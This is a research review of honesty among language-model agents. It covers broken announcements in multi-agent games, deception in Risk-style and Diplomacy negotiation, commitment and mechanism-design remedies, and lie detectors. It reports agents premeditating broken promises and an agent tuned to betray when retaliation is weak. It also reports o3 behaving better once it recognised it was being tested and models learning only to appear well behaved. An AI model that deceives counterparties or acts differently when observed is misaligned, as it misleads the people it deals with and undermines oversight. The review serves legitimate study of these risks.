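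Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 deviations from announced actions. Most explanations showed little or no recognition of the deviation, which the researchers take as a sign of unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deceit. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model that made no promise has little reason to discuss one.

### Plans, announcements and actions

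Largely the same team then let the agents write their own announcements in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five agents played each of the six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its action. It then saw everyone's actions and rated its trust in each of the others.

The private plan records what the agent intended when it spoke, which helps to distinguish lies from sincere promises that the agent later broke. No such record was available in the dispute over CICERO.

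The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents in single-model groups broke. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks in which the announcement had already contradicted the plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma:** diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
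| **El Farol Bar:** going pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons:** everyone gets nothing if the total catch is too large | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma:** everyone loses heavily if nobody volunteers | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| **Public Goods:** contributions help the group but cost the giver | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
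| **Weakest Link:** the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent, GPT-5.2 from 15.3 to 96.7, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.1 to 98.6.

Shi and colleagues emphasise that most breaks were premeditated, which is true where agents broke nearly all their announcements. But in four of the 17 combinations with any breaks, fewer than half of the breaks appeared in the agent's plan. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma usually announced what it planned to do, then changed course after hearing the others, much as CICERO could. The models also wrote their plans on request, so the plans may not reflect what produced their choices. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

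Broken announcements sometimes left the listeners better off. In the Diner's Dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average instead of the 2 they would each have earned if they had all kept their word. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements at almost the same rate, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. The Llama agents still gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, because the score measured whether words matched actions.

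Honesty did not always mean cooperation, either. In the same game, the Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second, mostly because they had stopped announcing the cheap dish. They kept ordering the expensive one, so their payoff stayed at about 2.00 throughout.

When the researchers mixed the models, some did much better than others. A lone Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average payoff of 0.82 a round, while they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. These payoffs imply that the majority almost always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and about half with Claude. The payoff gap was present from the first round and did not close.

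According to Shi and colleagues, Llama behaved as if announcements were binding, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. This fits the finding that Llama lost more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. But when Llama agents played only with each other, they also announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so part of the loss may come from a general tendency to order the cheap dish. And when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 a round, which one would not expect from this explanation.

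The largest gaps were in the El Farol Bar game, although Shi and colleagues describe them in their text as minimal. A lone Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7.40 a round, or 8.55 if it announced last. The Llamas kept announcing they would go and then staying home, and the Claude agent often had the bar to itself.

### Deals in a longer game

These games leave little room to bargain. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer game, based on the board game Risk. Four players, each with a secret objective, compete for territory. They can negotiate in private, but nothing enforces their deals. The researchers ran 82 games with one human and three AI players, then replayed the same starting positions with AI players only.

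A mixed group of six models kept 70.2 per cent of its agreements, compared with 65.4 per cent for the humans. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, although O'Neill and colleagues write in their summary that humans were significantly less reliable than the agents. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7 per cent, was clearly more reliable than the humans.

Judging by the agents' private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also more deceptive than the mixed group, sending a deceptive message in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the group. An agent can keep its agreements and still mislead its partners, for example by hiding an objective that conflicts with theirs. The researchers had no record of the humans' private reasoning, so they could not compare the agents with the humans on deception.

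In a larger set of games, prompting an agent to deceive when necessary raised its rate of deception from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent of negotiations and its win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. The share of agreements it kept fell only from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent. Prompting it to bargain harder or to ask for more support raised the win rate almost as much, to 30.9 per cent in each case. All of these gains were against other language models, which closed a deal in about 94 per cent of their negotiations.

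### Whether talk helps agents play together

Non-binding messages can change how agents play. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play four repeated two-player games, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. Agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Average payoffs were higher with messages in every game.

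Much of this steadying effect came from two models that, without messages, alternated between their options almost every round, even in a game where one option is always better. Adding unrelated text to the prompt also steadied one of these models, though less than a real message did, so part of the benefit did not depend on what the partner said. Messages made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and all five were framed as social or team situations. Lore and Heydari's earlier study found a similar steadying effect in most pairings, but in some networks of 50 agents, one-word messages made play more erratic than no messages.

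A dishonest agent can also use talk to mislead others. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used a Stag Hunt in which four players earn 10 each only if all of them hunt stag. In some games, one agent always announced "stag" but hunted hare, so the stag hunt could not succeed. The other agents chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second. Some models switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42 a round. Others kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45, although they had the full record of broken announcements.

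### Why the same model can look honest and dishonest

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in two of these experiments. As an informed sender, it revealed nearly everything it knew. When it was assigned an announcement, it acted differently from that announcement 56.6 per cent of the time. These results are compatible because the two tasks reward different things. In the sender experiment, by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the receiver corrected for any regular exaggeration, so a model lost nothing by being informative. In many of the announcement games, a player gains directly by not doing what it announced, and no one can correct for that afterwards.

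Prompts also affect behaviour, some much more than others. Telling senders to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference to how much they revealed, whereas explicit permission to deceive roughly quadrupled deception in O'Neill and colleagues' study. Both studies by Shi and colleagues told every agent to maximise its outcome. Neither included a version that omitted this instruction or asked agents to keep their word, so it is impossible to tell how often the instruction caused them to break it.

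Training also differs. Condorelli and Furlan's programs learned what to say from the receiver's responses over many thousands of rounds, and their behavior ended up close to the theory. Language models start with habits from earlier training, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave theirs no feedback from the receiver. A model trained to win at negotiation could behave more like the simple programs. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3, were tested only on reporting a fact, so the results on promises all come from older models.

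## Ways to make an agent's word believable, 2020 to 2026

In most of the experiments with language models, nothing held agents to what they said. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues listed several remedies besides costly signals: rules that reward honesty, cryptography that lets an agent share one fact and keep the rest private, commitment devices such as contracts and reputation, and norms against deception.

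### Rules that reward the truth

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, someone who values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10 and winning, so they bid less. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid instead. The table shows what a bidder with a value of 10 gains under that rule.

| Own bid | Best rival bid is 6 | Best rival bid is 8 | Best rival bid is 11 |
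|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **10 (honest)** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If a bidder values the item at 10, bidding 7 forfeits a profitable win when the best rival bid is 8, and bidding 12 wins at a loss when it is 11. Bidding one's true value is at least as good as any other bid whatever the rivals do, which Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) calls a dominant strategy. Bidders therefore don't need to trust or predict one another, but they do need to trust the auctioneer, who could see a bid of 10 and invent a rival bid of 9.9 to raise the price.

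A similar rule works for shared projects, but the fees may not cover the cost. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a version by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves in which each person pays the cost of the project minus the total value that everyone else reports. If a bridge costs 90 and three people value it at 40, 40 and 30, they pay 20, 20 and 10. None of them can lower their own fee by understating their value, but the fees add up to only 50, so someone else has to pay the other 40.

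Trade between two parties has the same difficulty. Suppose a seller and a buyer each have a private value for an object, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to make both honest is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.7, and an outsider has to contribute the remaining 0.3, which equals the entire gain from the trade. The subsidy averages 1/6 per meeting over all possible pairs of values.

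Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that without a subsidy, no rule that both parties would willingly accept can both make honesty an equilibrium and ensure that every worthwhile trade happens.

The limit applies to free-form haggling as well as to formal rules. A mediator could ask each party for its value and then bargain on its behalf exactly as that party would have done. Neither party would have a reason to lie to the mediator, who would already bluff for each party whenever that served the party's interest. A truthful rule can therefore reproduce the result of any equilibrium of any bargaining game, which economists call the revelation principle. If no truthful rule completes every worthwhile trade, free-form haggling can't either.

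In this example, the best rule without a subsidy completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a simple game already achieves this. Both parties name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52. A buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55 and gets the object, but a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers only 0.48 and does not. The parties miss 44 per cent of worthwhile trades, but these offer the smallest gains and account for only 16 per cent of the possible total.

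In the truthful version of this game, the parties report 0.4 and 0.6, and the rule forbids the trade even though the reports show that both would gain. If they could trade anyway, they would have a reason to shade their reports again, so honesty here depends on a commitment to forgo some trades that would benefit both.

The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that full efficiency is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the losses shrink as more buyers and sellers join the market. Moving a deal into a market with many traders may therefore encourage honesty more than improving communication between two agents.

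### Claims the listener can check

Evidence can make a claim credible without any special rule about prices. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove the quality of their goods or stay silent, but cannot fake proof. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If sellers of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4 all stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. The seller of quality 4 would do better to prove its quality. The remaining sellers would then average 2, so the seller of quality 3 would also disclose. That would lower the average to 1.5, giving the seller of quality 2 a reason to disclose too. Only the seller of quality 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

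This process can stop early. If proof costs 0.6, a seller of quality 2 keeps 1.4 by disclosing but gets 1.5 by staying silent along with the worst seller. Silence also becomes ambiguous when some sellers have no proof to give. If half the sellers at every quality level lack a certificate, buyers will pay about 2.17 for goods without one, so sellers of quality 2 who have certificates will hide them. Full disclosure also depends on buyers being suspicious. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are of average quality, sellers with below-average goods can get more than their goods are worth by staying silent.

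Evidence often contains more than the speaker wants to reveal. A buyer's agent may want to prove that it can afford a purchase without showing how much more it could pay. Cryptography can help. One simple method uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse.

Suppose the agent's client has €7,000 in the bank. The bank picks a long random number, gives it to the agent, hashes it seven times, and signs the result. To prove a balance of at least €5,000, the agent hashes the number twice and sends the result to the seller. The seller hashes it five more times and gets the value the bank signed. The agent cannot prove €8,000, because that would require running the hash backwards from the original number. The seller cannot tell how many times the agent applied the hash, so it learns only that the balance is at least €5,000. Zero-knowledge proofs extend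 this idea to much more complicated statements.

The claim is believable mainly because the bank signed it, and nobody can issue a comparable certificate for a preference. Two agents can use cryptography to compute whether the buyer's value exceeds the seller's without either revealing its number. But each still chooses which number to enter, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit still applies. A plan is even harder to prove, because the agent can change it afterward. An operator might prove which model it is running, but the other side would also need to know how that model behaves when it has a reason to lie. O'Neill and colleagues found that this can depend heavily on the model's instructions.

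Checking the result of a promise is often easier than checking the intention behind it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a client can delegate a task without trusting the agent if the result is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof. For open-ended research, the client needs either an agent it trusts or extensive supervision.

### Promises with a price

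A promise is more believable if the agent making it would lose something by breaking it. DeepMind's 2022 Diplomacy study, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested how far other players can create that loss by punishing agents that break agreements. Its agents exchanged formal offers instead of sentences. Under one protocol, two agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn. Under the other, they proposed exact moves for both sides, and an agreement took effect only if both chose the same proposal.

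When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won more often than agents that could not, by a factor of up to 1.56 with peace agreements and up to 2.49 with agreements on exact moves. Once agreements were no longer binding, some agents made them and then played whatever move would be best if the other side kept its word. These agents won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their agreements.

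One defence was to stop negotiating for the rest of the game with any agent that broke an agreement. This removed much of the advantage of breaking agreements. A stronger defence was to attack the offender. After a breach, a punishing agent chose the move that maximised its own chance of winning minus the offender's. For example, it would accept a fall in its own chance from 16 to 14 per cent if this cut the offender's from 14 to 10. Agents that broke agreements won much less often than punishing agents when the punishing agents outnumbered them.

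The researchers also tuned an agent to choose the best moment for betrayal. It broke its word only when the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7 per cent of its agreements and won 1 to 1.7 per cent more often than the punishing agents. Under the peace protocol, it first broke an agreement in turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53 per cent of the games in which it broke one. The agent resembles the hostile sender in Sobel's theory, which tells the truth until the gain from lying is large enough.

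Punishment worked well here partly because the programs always punished breaches. An agent free to learn would have a reason to let others do the punishing, since punishing lowers its own chance of winning. The researchers found that the arrangement was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. Breaches were also obvious because each agreement specified the permitted moves, whereas agents could more easily dispute whether someone had broken a promise in ordinary language to "stay friends".

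Punishment within one game does not work against a partner that leaves after a single deal. Reputation can allow later partners to punish it, but only if they can recognise it. Suppose the sender in the earlier worked case can open a new account for free. It exaggerates, gains 0.0144, and returns under another name with a clean record.

Partners can respond by distrusting newcomers. If every new account has to spend one round in the two-interval equilibrium, a sender that changes its name loses 0.0352, which is enough to deter exaggeration if the sender values the next round at least 41 per cent as much as the current one. But each honest newcomer also loses 0.0352, and so does its partner. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001 under the name "cheap pseudonyms". An identity that nobody can replace at will would avoid these losses.

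AI agents make identity harder to determine, because an operator can copy an agent, rename it, or replace the model behind an established name. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list standards for agent identity among the gaps in the infrastructure that other safeguards depend on. They expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with counterparties they do not know. An agent's good track record would then need to include who operated the agent and which version earned the record.

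Contracts can work between agents with no shared history. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, note that the law does not generally hold an AI agent itself liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be. Even if the agent were liable, it might have no reason to care. They therefore propose that a client and the agent it hires sign a contract in a formal language and place the payment in escrow with software that both sides have checked.

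In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. Escrow software holds €300 and releases it, without asking the family, once the agency's agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the contract's goal has been met. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets a refund. The arrangement binds both sides, because the family cannot withhold payment for finished work and the agency cannot collect it early.

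The contract must define success precisely, and a good hotel is harder to define than a confirmed booking. To judge a hotel, the parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and accept as final the model's rating based on photos and reviews. Flattering photos could still mislead the model. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms, and their construction covers only one agent under one contract.

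Commitment devices can support threats as well as promises. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver can lock the steering wheel to make the threat not to swerve believable. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that devices requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than devices that one party can use alone.

### Honest models and lie detectors

Another approach is to build agents that tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues argued for public standards under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false, and institutions should assess systems before and after release. They chose truthfulness over honesty partly because an assessor can compare a statement with the facts without knowing what the system believes.

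This advantage largely disappears in a negotiation, because nobody outside the agent can look up its lowest acceptable price or its plan for the next turn. A truthful agent can also mislead by omission, as CICERO could when its filters withheld damaging messages. And a standard helps the other side only if that side can tell that this agent meets it.

Training can reduce dishonesty, at least in tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. The rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model more often recognised that it was being tested, which itself made it behave better, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller. The tests mostly concerned honesty towards the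 people the model works for, and a company could want its agent to be frank with its own staff but evasive with a supplier.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* that deception is hard to detect or remove with current training methods, because a model may learn only to appear well behaved. That makes independent ways of catching lies more valuable.

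Some detectors read the model's internal activity. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a simple classifier of this kind caught 95 to 99 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's deceptive answers in their tests, with its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. A negotiating partner would also rarely have access to the other side's model.

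The Diplomacy detector in *Should I Trust You?* needs only the messages and the board. It takes a proposal, such as Austria asking Italy to support its army in Serbia, and uses CICERO's estimates to answer three questions:

- **Bait:** how much would Italy gain by accepting, if Austria kept its word?
- **Switch:** how much would Italy lose if it accepted and Austria betrayed it?
- **Edge:** how much would Austria gain from Italy's acceptance if it planned a betrayal?

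A classifier combines the answers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages between human players, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies.

| Detector | Share of its accusations that were right | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| *Should I Trust You?* | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to judge each message | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Human players | 25.2% | 20.3% |

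The detector made 20 accusations, and 19 were correct. It missed 61 lies, 41 of them in messages where it found no explicit proposal to evaluate. An accusation is therefore strong evidence of a lie, but passing the check only lowered the chance that a message was a lie from 8 per cent to 6 per cent. On a separate set of games that included CICERO, human reviewers upheld 73 per cent of the detector's accusations. The method also needs a program that can estimate the value of every position, which few real negotiations offer. The researchers warn that future systems could use such work to hide their deception better.

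The law has so far concentrated on whether machines disclose that they are machines, which is a narrower kind of honesty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to get them to buy something or to influence their vote. Neither law requires an AI agent to identify itself to another AI agent.

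Disclosure may also disadvantage the agent. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, where players knew they would face a bot, people lied to CICERO more often than to one another.
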